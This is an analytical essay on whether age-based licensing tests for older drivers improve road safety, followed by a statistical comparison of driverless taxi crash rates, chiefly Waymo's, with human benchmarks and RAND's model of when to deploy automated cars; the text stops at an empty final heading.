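*Some consequences of different older driver licensing procedures in Australia* (Langford, Fitzharris and Newstead, 2002; published in full in 2004) compared Victoria, which doesn't assess drivers by age, with states that do. It could not show that older drivers in those states had fewer fatal and serious crashes, either per head or per licensed driver, and Victoria's record may have been significantly better. A related study found that drivers aged 80 and over had more crashes per licence and per hour of driving in Sydney, which tested them, than in Melbourne, which didn't.

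The main weakness is that the states differ in ways other than their licensing rules, such as their roads and traffic. Rates per licence are also misleading. If a test persuades people who hardly drive to give up their licences, the remaining licence holders drive more on average, so crashes per licence can rise while the number of crashes falls. This may explain NHTSA's finding, which the Highway Loss Data Institute cites, that older drivers under the Illinois test had fewer crashes per head of population but more per licensed driver. Langford and colleagues tried to calculate rates per kilometre, but the errors in the distance data were too large.

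Siren and Haustein report another Australian result, from Ross and colleagues (2011), that is harder to explain away. Older people who were subject to age-based medical tests were 1.5 to 2.2 times as likely to say that they didn't drive. Yet the share of older drivers with poor sight or impaired thinking was about the same in states with and without the tests. If the tests had been removing mainly impaired drivers, that share should have been lower in the states that used them.

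### Memory tests and the people who then walk

Denmark added a cognitive test to licence renewals for older drivers in 2006. Siren and Meng (2012), in *Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits*, compared fatal crashes before and after the change and found no significant difference in the number of older drivers involved. But significantly more older people died while walking, cycling or otherwise travelling without a vehicle around them, and there was no such increase among younger people. Siren and Meng infer that the test led older people to switch from driving to more dangerous ways of travelling.

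Having younger road users as a comparison group helps. Still, this is a simple before-and-after count in a small country, where a few deaths can change the result, and finding no drop in crashes among drivers does not show that the test prevented none.

From June 2009, Japan required drivers aged 75 and over to take a cognitive test when renewing their licences. Those who did badly kept their licences unless they later broke a traffic rule and a doctor diagnosed dementia. Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara, in *Increased traffic injuries among older unprotected road users*, tracked monthly injuries to pedestrians and cyclists from 2005 to 2016. They divided the injury rate in each older age group by the rate among people aged 70 to 74, who did not take the test, and checked whether the trend in this ratio changed slope.

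Among women aged 75 to 84, the ratio began to rise when the test was introduced and rose by about 0.08 to 0.09 over three years. Among men aged 80 and over, it turned upwards only after June 2012, by which time every driver covered had taken the test, and it then rose by 0.22 to 0.33 over four and a half years. Ichikawa and colleagues attributed the increases to people switching from driving to walking and cycling. They had found earlier that the test did not reduce crashes among the drivers themselves.

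That explanation is plausible, but the injury rates were falling over the period, and only their ratio to the rate among people aged 70 to 74 rose. Among women, the rate in that younger group seems to have fallen faster than in the older groups. If women reaching 70 in 2016 were more likely to drive than those who reached it ten years earlier, they would have walked and cycled less, and the ratio could have risen even if the test had no effect. The delay among men also needs explaining. Because the study combines deaths with injuries, most of them minor, it does not show that deaths rose.

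In March 2017 Japan made the test stricter. A driver who did badly now had to see a doctor before renewing, and could lose the licence after a diagnosis of dementia. Inada and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect from police data for 2012 to 2019, allowing for the existing decline in crashes. According to The Hospitalist, they found 3,670 fewer collisions among drivers aged 75 and over (interval 2,104 to 5,125) and 959 more injuries to pedestrians and cyclists (24 to 1,834). Crashes fell among men but not among women.

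So the stricter rule probably reduced collisions but added roughly one pedestrian or cyclist injury for every four collisions avoided. That increase in injuries is very uncertain, since the lower end of its interval is close to zero. Collisions and injuries also aren't equivalent, because one collision may hurt several people or nobody. Siren, commenting on the study, pointed out that its rates are per head of population, so they don't show whether the remaining drivers were any safer. Inada suspects they weren't. In Streetsblog California's *Study* (2023), he attributes the fall in collisions mostly to fewer old people driving.

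### Counting the safe drivers who lose their licences

A test can be fairly accurate and still fail more safe drivers than unsafe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of 10,000 older drivers are unsafe, and that all of them take a test that fails 80% of unsafe drivers (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of safe ones (its specificity). The test fails 400 of the 500 unsafe drivers and 950 of the 9,500 safe ones. If everyone who fails loses their licence, about 2.4 safe drivers lose theirs for each unsafe driver taken off the road.

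With p for the share of drivers who are unsafe, the general formula is:

safe drivers removed per unsafe driver removed = (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) ÷ (p × sensitivity)

The result depends heavily on p, as the table shows for the same test and the same 10,000 drivers.

| Share unsafe | Unsafe drivers removed | Safe drivers removed | Safe per unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 6.1 |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 2.4 |
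| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 0.5 |

This is the statistical case for testing people whom a doctor or police officer has already picked out, since a larger share of them will be unsafe. Another remedy is a second test. Suppose the 1,350 drivers who fail in the 5% example then take a road test that is right nine times in ten, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. Then 360 unsafe drivers and 95 safe ones lose their licences, or about one safe driver for every four unsafe. However, 140 unsafe drivers keep driving, instead of 100 with the first test alone.

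Japan's 2017 rule also has two stages. Streetsblog California reports that 674 drivers lost their licences in the rule's first six months, while the test flagged nearly 30,000 others who were free to go on driving. Many of them seem to have stopped anyway. A second test can't keep safe drivers on the road if they give up before taking it or because the first result alarmed them.

Taking safe drivers off the road also prevents crashes, which makes a screening programme look better than it is. Suppose a safe driver has a 1% chance of crashing in a year and an unsafe driver has a 5% chance. Taking away all 1,350 licences would prevent about 30 crashes, 20 involving unsafe drivers and nearly 10 involving safe ones. A researcher comparing crashes before and after would count all 30 as a success for the test.

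### What people lose when they stop

Chihuri and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on people who stop driving and found that stopping was linked with depressive symptoms. *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults* cites a systematic review that identified a significant decline in general health as one of the consequences. Illness makes people stop driving, so some of them would have become depressed or frail anyway. But losing the car probably does some harm, especially in the country, where Hamann and colleagues note that there may be no buses or taxis.

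Redelmeier and colleagues (2012) avoided part of this problem by comparing patients in Ontario with themselves, before and after a doctor warned them that they were unfit to drive. The patients had fewer serious crashes after the warning, but they also made more emergency visits for depression and returned less often to the doctor who had warned them. Doctors may have given some warnings because of a recent crash, in which case part of the improvement would have happened anyway. Even so, the study suggests that doctors' warnings can prevent crashes but can also harm patients' mental health and their relations with the doctor.

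### Age limits, individual assessment and restricted licences

Illinois has just raised the age for compulsory road tests from 79 to 87 under its Road Safety and Fairness Act, though drivers aged 79 to 86 must still renew in person every four years, according to Jalopnik's *Illinois Decides Old People Don't Actually Need Mandatory Driving Tests*. Before the change, the Daily Herald's *Is Illinois' mandatory road test for seniors fair?* quoted a 75-year-old who called the test discriminatory and said he had not had a ticket in about 50 years. AARP Illinois (2024), the state branch of a lobby group for older Americans, argued alongside lawmakers that the right to drive should depend on ability and not age. A road test does measure ability, but Illinois used age to decide who had to take it.

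Supporters of the change also cited state figures showing that drivers aged 75 and over had a lower crash rate in 2023 than any younger group. This is weak evidence for the change, because people that age drive few miles and Illinois was still testing many of them at the time. The better argument for the new law is that it keeps in-person renewal, the rule with the most evidence behind it. However, it halves the number of visits for drivers aged 81 to 86, who used to renew every two years. Researchers will be able to compare these drivers before and after the change, which the Highway Loss Data Institute could not do.

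Britain may instead tighten its rules, with a plan for compulsory eye tests for drivers over 70. The American evidence gives this limited support. Tefft found no effect of eye tests below age 85, and Hamann and colleagues cite a Utah study in which compulsory eye tests from age 65 did not reduce deaths or injuries relative to drivers aged 45 to 64. But eye tests seemed to help the oldest drivers in places where they could otherwise renew their licences without appearing in person. Siren and Haustein describe Britain as relying on drivers' own reports of their health. A test there might therefore do some good among the very old, partly by persuading people to stop driving.

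A proposal in Italy would ban drivers over 85 from motorways. It seems badly aimed, since older drivers have the most trouble at junctions, which motorways lack. Those who still made the journey would have to use the roads where they are most likely to crash.

The best argument for age rules is that they don't rely on drivers to notice their own decline. New South Wales requires drivers to have an annual medical from age 75. Professor Pond, a doctor there, says in the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners article *GPs’ role in elderly driver tests in focus* that people with some cognitive impairment often lose insight into their driving. The article also mentions that Australian road deaths among people aged 75 and over rose from 165 to 188 in a year. This is weaker support because the figures count older people who died rather than deaths caused by older drivers, and a rise of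 23 could easily be chance.

The neurologist Matthew Rizzo told The Hospitalist that he finds only weak and inconsistent effects of age itself. The large effects come from declining sight and thinking, which vary enormously among people of the same age. Rizzo was the lead author of American guidelines from 2010 that discourage screening by age and advise doctors to assess people with diagnosed cognitive disorders. Individual assessment is fairer to safe drivers, but it is hard to find impaired drivers in time, and assessment often begins only after a crash. Hamann and colleagues report that most referrals in Iowa come from examinations at the licence office or from crashes, and few from doctors, families or the drivers themselves. The University of Iowa Injury Prevention Research Center (2025) found that referrals from licensing officials were more likely to end in a restricted licence, while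 drivers referred by police or doctors were more likely to lose their licence.

A restricted licence is an option between a full licence and none. In New South Wales, drivers aged 85 and over can skip the road test if they accept a licence that usually keeps them within five or ten kilometres of home. Transport for NSW's *Evaluation of changes to the older driver licensing system in 2008* (2018) found that drivers with these licences had an 18% lower crash rate than drivers of the same age with full ones. But that rate is per driver, and nobody measured how far either group drove. If the restricted drivers drove 30% less, their crash rate per kilometre would have been about 17% higher (0.82 ÷ 0.70 = 1.17). The evaluation could not link any fall in crashes to the 2008 reforms as a whole, which also brought in earlier medical checks and less frequent road tests.

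Siren and Haustein cite a Canadian study that found a much larger difference: restricted drivers had an 87% lower risk of causing a crash than unrestricted ones, after correction for age and sex. Much of that difference probably reflects who gets restrictions and how little they drive. Cox reports that many Iowa drivers who received restrictions had already decided to cut back. But Siren and Haustein also describe American research in which people were less likely to reduce or give up driving in states that offered restricted licences. Because a pass-or-fail test can remove many safe drivers, this is a reason to prefer restrictions even if they prevent few crashes.

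### Does tolerance of old drivers extend to machines?

According to IIHS figures, drivers aged 85 and over are in about five times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers in their early forties, and most American states let them drive without a road test. One might conclude that society has accepted this fivefold risk and should accept a driverless car that is no more dangerous than those older drivers.

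But laws are a poor guide to how much risk people accept, and may permit more than the public would choose. Victoria and New South Wales have similar populations but quite different rules. *News Coverage of Older Drivers’ Fatal Car Crashes* reports that 80% of respondents in a 2019 Japanese police survey wanted the licensing of older drivers revised further. Even among older drivers in New South Wales, 19% thought the road tests were too infrequent and only 6% thought they were too frequent.

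The fivefold figure also overstates the danger to other people, because it includes crashes that kill only the old driver or a passenger. If licensing laws show a tolerance for danger to others, that tolerance is nearer to 1.2 times the middle-aged rate, the AAA Foundation's figure for drivers aged 80 and over. The total danger is also small because the oldest people drive so little, whereas a taxi company would drive as many miles as it could sell.

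Licensing authorities seem to tolerate dangerous older drivers partly because they can't easily tell them from safe ones. An authority may leave a dangerous 85-year-old on the road because any test strict enough to catch that person would also take licences from several safe drivers. Cars that all run the same software don't have this problem. A regulator who finds the software dangerous can suspend it without taking a licence from any safe driver, and can make the company fix it, which is seldom possible with an ageing brain. The regulator therefore has less reason to tolerate a known fault in software than in a driver, but still needs good evidence, because suspending software that is safer than people would lead to more deaths.

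The old driver's interest also counts, and the law accepts some danger to others so that old people can get about. A driverless taxi company that loses its permit loses only money, but an old person who can no longer drive and lives where there are no buses may get from its taxis most of what the licence used to provide. That passenger's need is a reason to allow the taxi some risk, though a much weaker one if the passenger is a 30-year-old who could have taken the train.

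## Driverless car crash rates against human benchmarks

Whether a driverless taxi needs any such allowance depends on how often it crashes compared with the people driving around it. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), found 68% fewer crashes. The two figures are compatible because they cover crashes of different severity and use different human benchmarks.

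### How to build a human benchmark

To build its human benchmark, Waymo starts with police records from the counties where its cars operate and counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A fleet's own record also counts vehicles, because a collision between one of its cars and somebody else's adds only one entry. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the first rate would make it look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

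Waymo then divides the number of human crashes by the miles people drove, which come from official traffic estimates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven little. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would make the benchmark too low.

Waymo then corrects the human benchmark for crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the recorded rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The size of this correction is uncertain, and the older NHTSA estimate that Goodall cites was 15%. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a corrected benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. The reduction would be 78% if 15% of injury crashes went unreported, and 74% with no correction. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or for crashes that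 set off an airbag, so those benchmarks are probably somewhat low.

The last step adjusts for where the fleet drives:

benchmark = sum over areas of (fleet's share of miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in its suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.4. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre should have a benchmark of 5.2, the rate at which people would crash if they drove where the taxis do. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so a fleet that does a lot of night driving faces a benchmark that is too strict.

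For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either.

### Waymo's results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The headline results are percentages and differences, but the counts behind them are easy to recover, because

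reduction = 1 − (observed crashes ÷ expected crashes)

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8% before rounding. The expected number is therefore 55 ÷ 0.948, or about 58, and the observed number is 3. The city figures are consistent with this total, implying one such crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The same calculation gives the values in the other rows.

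| Outcome of crash | Expected at human rate | Observed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, the true average over that distance could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 (the 95% interval), so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo also relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as unknown when it can't get the report in time. But even ten serious crashes would have been an 83% reduction.

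The largest reductions are at junctions, where the oldest human drivers have most trouble. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Injury crashes with cyclists fell by 86% and with pedestrians by 93%. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car in front.

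### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by adjusting the driverless crash count rather than adding missing crashes to the human one. They read the companies' written accounts of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises the driverless cars' crash rate.

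From July 2021 to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 372 crashes on public roads while driverless. The researchers judged 64 of them police-reportable or possibly so. That is 1.28 per million miles over 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, who covered 222 billion miles in the same four urban areas. The driverless rate was 68% lower, though allowing for chance, the reduction could be anything from 60% to 75%. The reduction in crashes with injuries was 81%.

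The result depends heavily on this sorting. If the researchers had counted all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million, or 1.8 times the human rate. But Waymo would have needed 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which means the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 they set aside. They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which they found in 16% of the crashes they had set aside across all companies. Adding 16% of Waymo's 308 would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

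Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo, but their data are less so. The company wrote the crash accounts and supplied the mileage.

They also found no sign of an improvement for cyclists. Waymo's cars had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Even the lower end would be only a 62% reduction, well short of Waymo's 86%. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Waymo's covers only crashes with injuries and its benchmark gives more weight to busy streets, where there are probably more cyclists.

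### Why San Francisco looks so different

The table sets the two sources side by side.

| City | Fewer injury crashes, Waymo's figures to June 2026 | Fewer police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24 | Waymo crashes in the 2021–24 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% | 31 |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% | 6 |
| Austin | 84% | 3% more | 2 |

The San Francisco result is hard to explain. Austin's figure in the third column can be ignored, because two crashes in about half a million miles are too few to estimate the true rate reliably.

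Part of the answer is that the 35% includes crashes that damaged cars but injured no one. In Teoh and colleagues' figures for San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 0.31 injury crashes per million miles, about 75% fewer than the 1.27 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on only five crashes.

The rest of the gap comes mostly from which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Teoh and colleagues compared the cars, which kept roughly to the city of San Francisco, with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Those drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the 1.27 to 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark would still be 3.6 times as high, presumably in large part because Waymo gives most weight to the crowded streets where its taxis work. Waymo's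 latest injury crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 64% below the corrected benchmark of 1.87 and 90% below Waymo's own.

Police records may understate minor human crashes in the San Francisco area. More than half of the human crashes recorded there involved an injury, against 29% in Phoenix. Arizona requires a police report for damage of $300 or more and California for $1,000, so the Phoenix benchmark includes more small crashes, which makes Waymo look better in Phoenix. The official mileage for the San Francisco area also rose by 29% in 2024, when Waymo did most of its driving. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data. Against the 2023 human crash rate, Waymo's crash reduction for 2024 would have been 48% instead of 31%.

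Driverless cars should be compared with human drivers on the same streets, so Waymo's approach is better in principle. But the adjustment makes a large difference, and Waymo has an interest in the result. It does publish the crash counts and miles for each small area, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Its injury rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's advantage over human drivers therefore differs between cities mainly because the benchmarks differ.

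### Insurance claims

Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. A liability claim is someone else's demand for compensation for injury or damage that the insured driver may have caused, so this measure leaves out most crashes that were plainly another driver's fault.

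Driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than would be expected of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with about 75 and 25 expected for human drivers. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be nearer 70%.

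Waymo's cars are new and carry modern safety equipment, while the average car on the road is much older. Swiss Re therefore made a second comparison with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo (2024) reported that the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for damage claims and 90% for injury claims. Even the small change in the injury figure, from 92% to 90%, implies that the number of claims expected from human drivers fell from about 25 to about 20, so people in newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

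### Kinds of crash, and cars with nobody in them

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines what kinds of crashes automated cars have, not how often they crash, so Jang did not need mileage data and was able to include every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang used a language model to sort the crash accounts into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes.

Under every definition Jang tried, crashes during turns across oncoming traffic and single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share for turns across oncoming traffic, and 0.19 to 0.56 times for single-vehicle crashes. In rear-end crashes serious enough to count, automated cars hit another vehicle only 0.12 times as often as they were hit. For human drivers the two are equally common by definition, since each such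 crash has one striking car and one struck car.

The language model classified the type of crash correctly only 74% of the time. Its classifications also tended to follow the companies' accounts of events. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues' judgements of which car struck which may be biased in the same way, since they read the same sort of company accounts.

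Driverless car crashes are less likely to injure anyone, partly because the cars are often empty. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human-driven cars, a gap of about 37 percentage points. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the share with an injury rose to 44% and the gap shrank to 22 points. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

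Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which accounts for a small part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. If those had hurt people as often as the crashes of occupied cars, the reduction would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Airbag deployments are a useful check because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is as large as its reduction in injuries.

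An empty car is safer per mile because it has no occupants to injure, but those miles take nobody anywhere. A car driving to its next passenger adds traffic that a private driver would not have caused. At Waymo's injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased, which is unlikely. When a taxi ride replaces a train journey, however, every mile adds some risk.

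### Choosing other humans

All of these results except Swiss Re's second comparison use the average driver as the benchmark, including drunk drivers. Goodall's estimates allow a rough test against stricter benchmarks. One is the model driver, who crashes two-thirds as often as the average driver. In the same data, people driving with a child in the back seat, a good example of a low-risk group, crashed only a third as often as the average driver.

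The table shows Waymo's reduction in crashes against each human benchmark. The figures depend on the assumption that groups of drivers differ by as much in police-reportable crashes and injury crashes as they do in the source data. For newer cars, the table uses Swiss Re's figures for damage and injury claims.

| Human comparator | Fewer police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | Fewer injury crashes (Waymo) |
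|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 68% | 82% |
| Drivers of newer cars | 63% | 78% |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers | 53% | 73% |
| Drivers with a child in the back | 5% | 46% |

Waymo's cars still compare well with model drivers, but on Teoh and colleagues' count they are about level with a parent taking a child to school. The last row is the least reliable, because few of the crashes in Goodall's data can have involved a child in the back. In San Francisco, the model driver would have about the same crash rate as Waymo on Teoh and colleagues' broad benchmark. A benchmark for the city's own streets would restore much of Waymo's lead.

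Waymo uses its own version of the model driver in simulations, one who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the danger. It doesn't calculate a crash rate for this driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Professional drivers would be another natural benchmark, but Waymo has found no public data on crashes and mileage for taxis or ride-hailing. Goodall suggests buses, whose drivers have special training and licences. But buses have 408 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 214 for cars, probably because buses spend their time on busy streets. A benchmark based on professional drivers would therefore need adjusting for location, like any other.

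Someone deciding whether to take a Waymo home needs to compare its safety with that of their own driving, and a parent who drives carefully may gain little safety. The average human crash rate is a more useful benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, provided the taxis replace ordinary drivers.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the human one. They took the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Write F for the chance of a death in any one mile, so that F is 0.0000000109. The chance of getting through n miles without a death is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times:

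chance of no deaths = (1 − F)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, a fleet that was really as deadly as people should have no more than a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, a distance Kalra and Paddock thought out of reach for test fleets. Waymo's fleet is now far larger and has almost covered that distance. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million six months later.

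But the figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least the two fatal crashes that Slotkin described. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. By the same reasoning, a fleet would need about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027, but more people may have died in crashes involving its cars by then.

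Kalra and Paddock at RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of confirming that its death rate is 20% below the human rate. The required distance falls quickly as the improvement grows. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes, and proposes a method for fleets that have had ten or fewer.

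Deaths per mile is also the wrong measure for a fleet, for the same reason Waymo counted crashed vehicles. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate records one death over both cars' miles, but each car has been in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in their four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none up to the end of 2024 was unremarkable. Over 271.3 million miles, they would be in about six.

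If two is the full count, Waymo's cars had a third of the six fatal crashes expected. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is also rough because the expected figure doesn't account for where Waymo's cars drive, and one or two uncounted crashes would weaken the result considerably.

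With so few deaths, it also matters whether the driverless car helped cause them. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, a man in Dallas died when a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Such a crash counts against Waymo just as much as a fatal crash caused by a Waymo running a red light. The human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless, so the comparison is fair over many crashes, but with only two or three the result is mostly luck.

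For now the best evidence on deaths is indirect. Serious injuries and deaths together are down by 95%, and a car that avoids nearly all serious injuries probably prevents some deaths too. Waymo also rebuilt fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is weaker because Waymo ran the simulation itself, and a simulation includes only the dangers that someone put in.

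### Companies that publish no mileage

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage but other companies don't, so it is impossible to know how often those companies' cars crash.

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They also counted 10 crashes of cars run by Zoox, another robotaxi developer, at least nine with a human driver aboard. These counts can't be turned into rates. Police-reportable crashes made up 35% of Cruise's crashes and 18% of Waymo's. The difference could mean that Cruise's cars had more serious crashes or fewer trivial ones.

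Companies fill in crash reports differently, so sorting the reports by company takes care. For the driver of a driverless car, Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that searching for "none" alone would return 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company, which a researcher might mistake for data on the whole industry. With Waymo excluded, automated cars were still much less likely than human-driven cars to be the striking car in a rear-end crash, but the interval runs from zero to nearly half the human ratio, and the method can't show how often the automated cars crashed. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so it would be unwise to assume that companies that don't publish theirs resemble Waymo.

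Waymo's record also does not automatically apply to its next city or its next software release. In a paper on insurance pricing, Jang points out that each new release may change the risk suddenly, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes in four cities to estimate how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own record and how much to the record elsewhere. Even after 116 million miles in total, the city's own record deserved only 12% to 46% of the weight, and any single version of the software has driven far fewer miles than that total.

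Waymo's injury rate is similar across five cities, which is a fair reason to expect good results in a sixth. But all five have mild winters, and both Waymo's crash data and its human benchmarks include little driving in snow, so its record is a poor guide to how the cars would perform in Boston in January.

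## Models of when to deploy and whose driving to replace

If Boston waits until driverless cars have a record in snow, people will go on driving there in the meantime, and some of them will kill somebody. In 2017 two researchers at RAND built a model of what that kind of waiting might cost the whole United States. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe how it estimates road deaths in each future year, once with automated cars and once without them. In outline, the calculation for any year is

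deaths = (human-driven miles × human death rate) + (automated miles × automated death rate)

The user chooses the following inputs, which the model doesn't predict: how much driving would grow without automated cars, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when automated cars arrive and how widely they spread, how they affect the amount people travel, how safe they are at launch and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought.

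In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used it to compare three rules, which would let consumers buy automated cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) says the researchers tried 500 scenarios. In the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in any of them, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, the 10% rule did better in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), estimated that the 10% rule would save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

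Very little of that can come from the initial 10% improvement in safety. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Switching every driver at once to a car that was 10% safer and never improved would have saved about 3,700 lives a year, or 111,000 over 30 years. The larger totals depend on the cars improving after launch and on people buying them.

In RAND's published example, starting to replace human drivers earlier matters more than improving the technology faster. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of driving after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, cars go on sale in 2040, when they are already nearly perfect, and reach 80% of driving in 30 years, saving 580,000 lives. Selling the cars early speeds up the technology by only about five years (2035 instead of 2040),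 but they start replacing human drivers 20 years earlier.

### A small version of the model

The same effect appears in a much simpler calculation. Suppose 400,000 people would die on the roads each decade without automated cars. The table compares launching a slightly safer car now with launching a much safer one in 20 years. The number of lives saved each decade is 400,000 times the automated share of driving times the safety gain.

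| Decade | Early launch: share of miles, safety gain | Lives saved | Late launch: share of miles, safety gain | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10%, 10% | 4,000 | none | 0 |
| Second | 30%, 50% | 60,000 | none | 0 |
| Third | 50%, 90% | 180,000 | 10%, 90% | 36,000 |
| Total | | 244,000 | | 36,000 |

Early launch saves 208,000 more lives. Most of the difference (144,000) comes in the third decade, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but far more people have one under early launch.

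Waiting can save more lives than launching early if people take up the safer car quickly enough. Suppose engineers could produce the 90% car after ten years without selling any earlier version. If buyers then took it up at the original pace, waiting would save 144,000 lives, fewer than early launch. But if people trusted the safer car enough that it did 30% of driving in the second decade and 50% in the third, waiting would save 288,000.

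### Four assumptions

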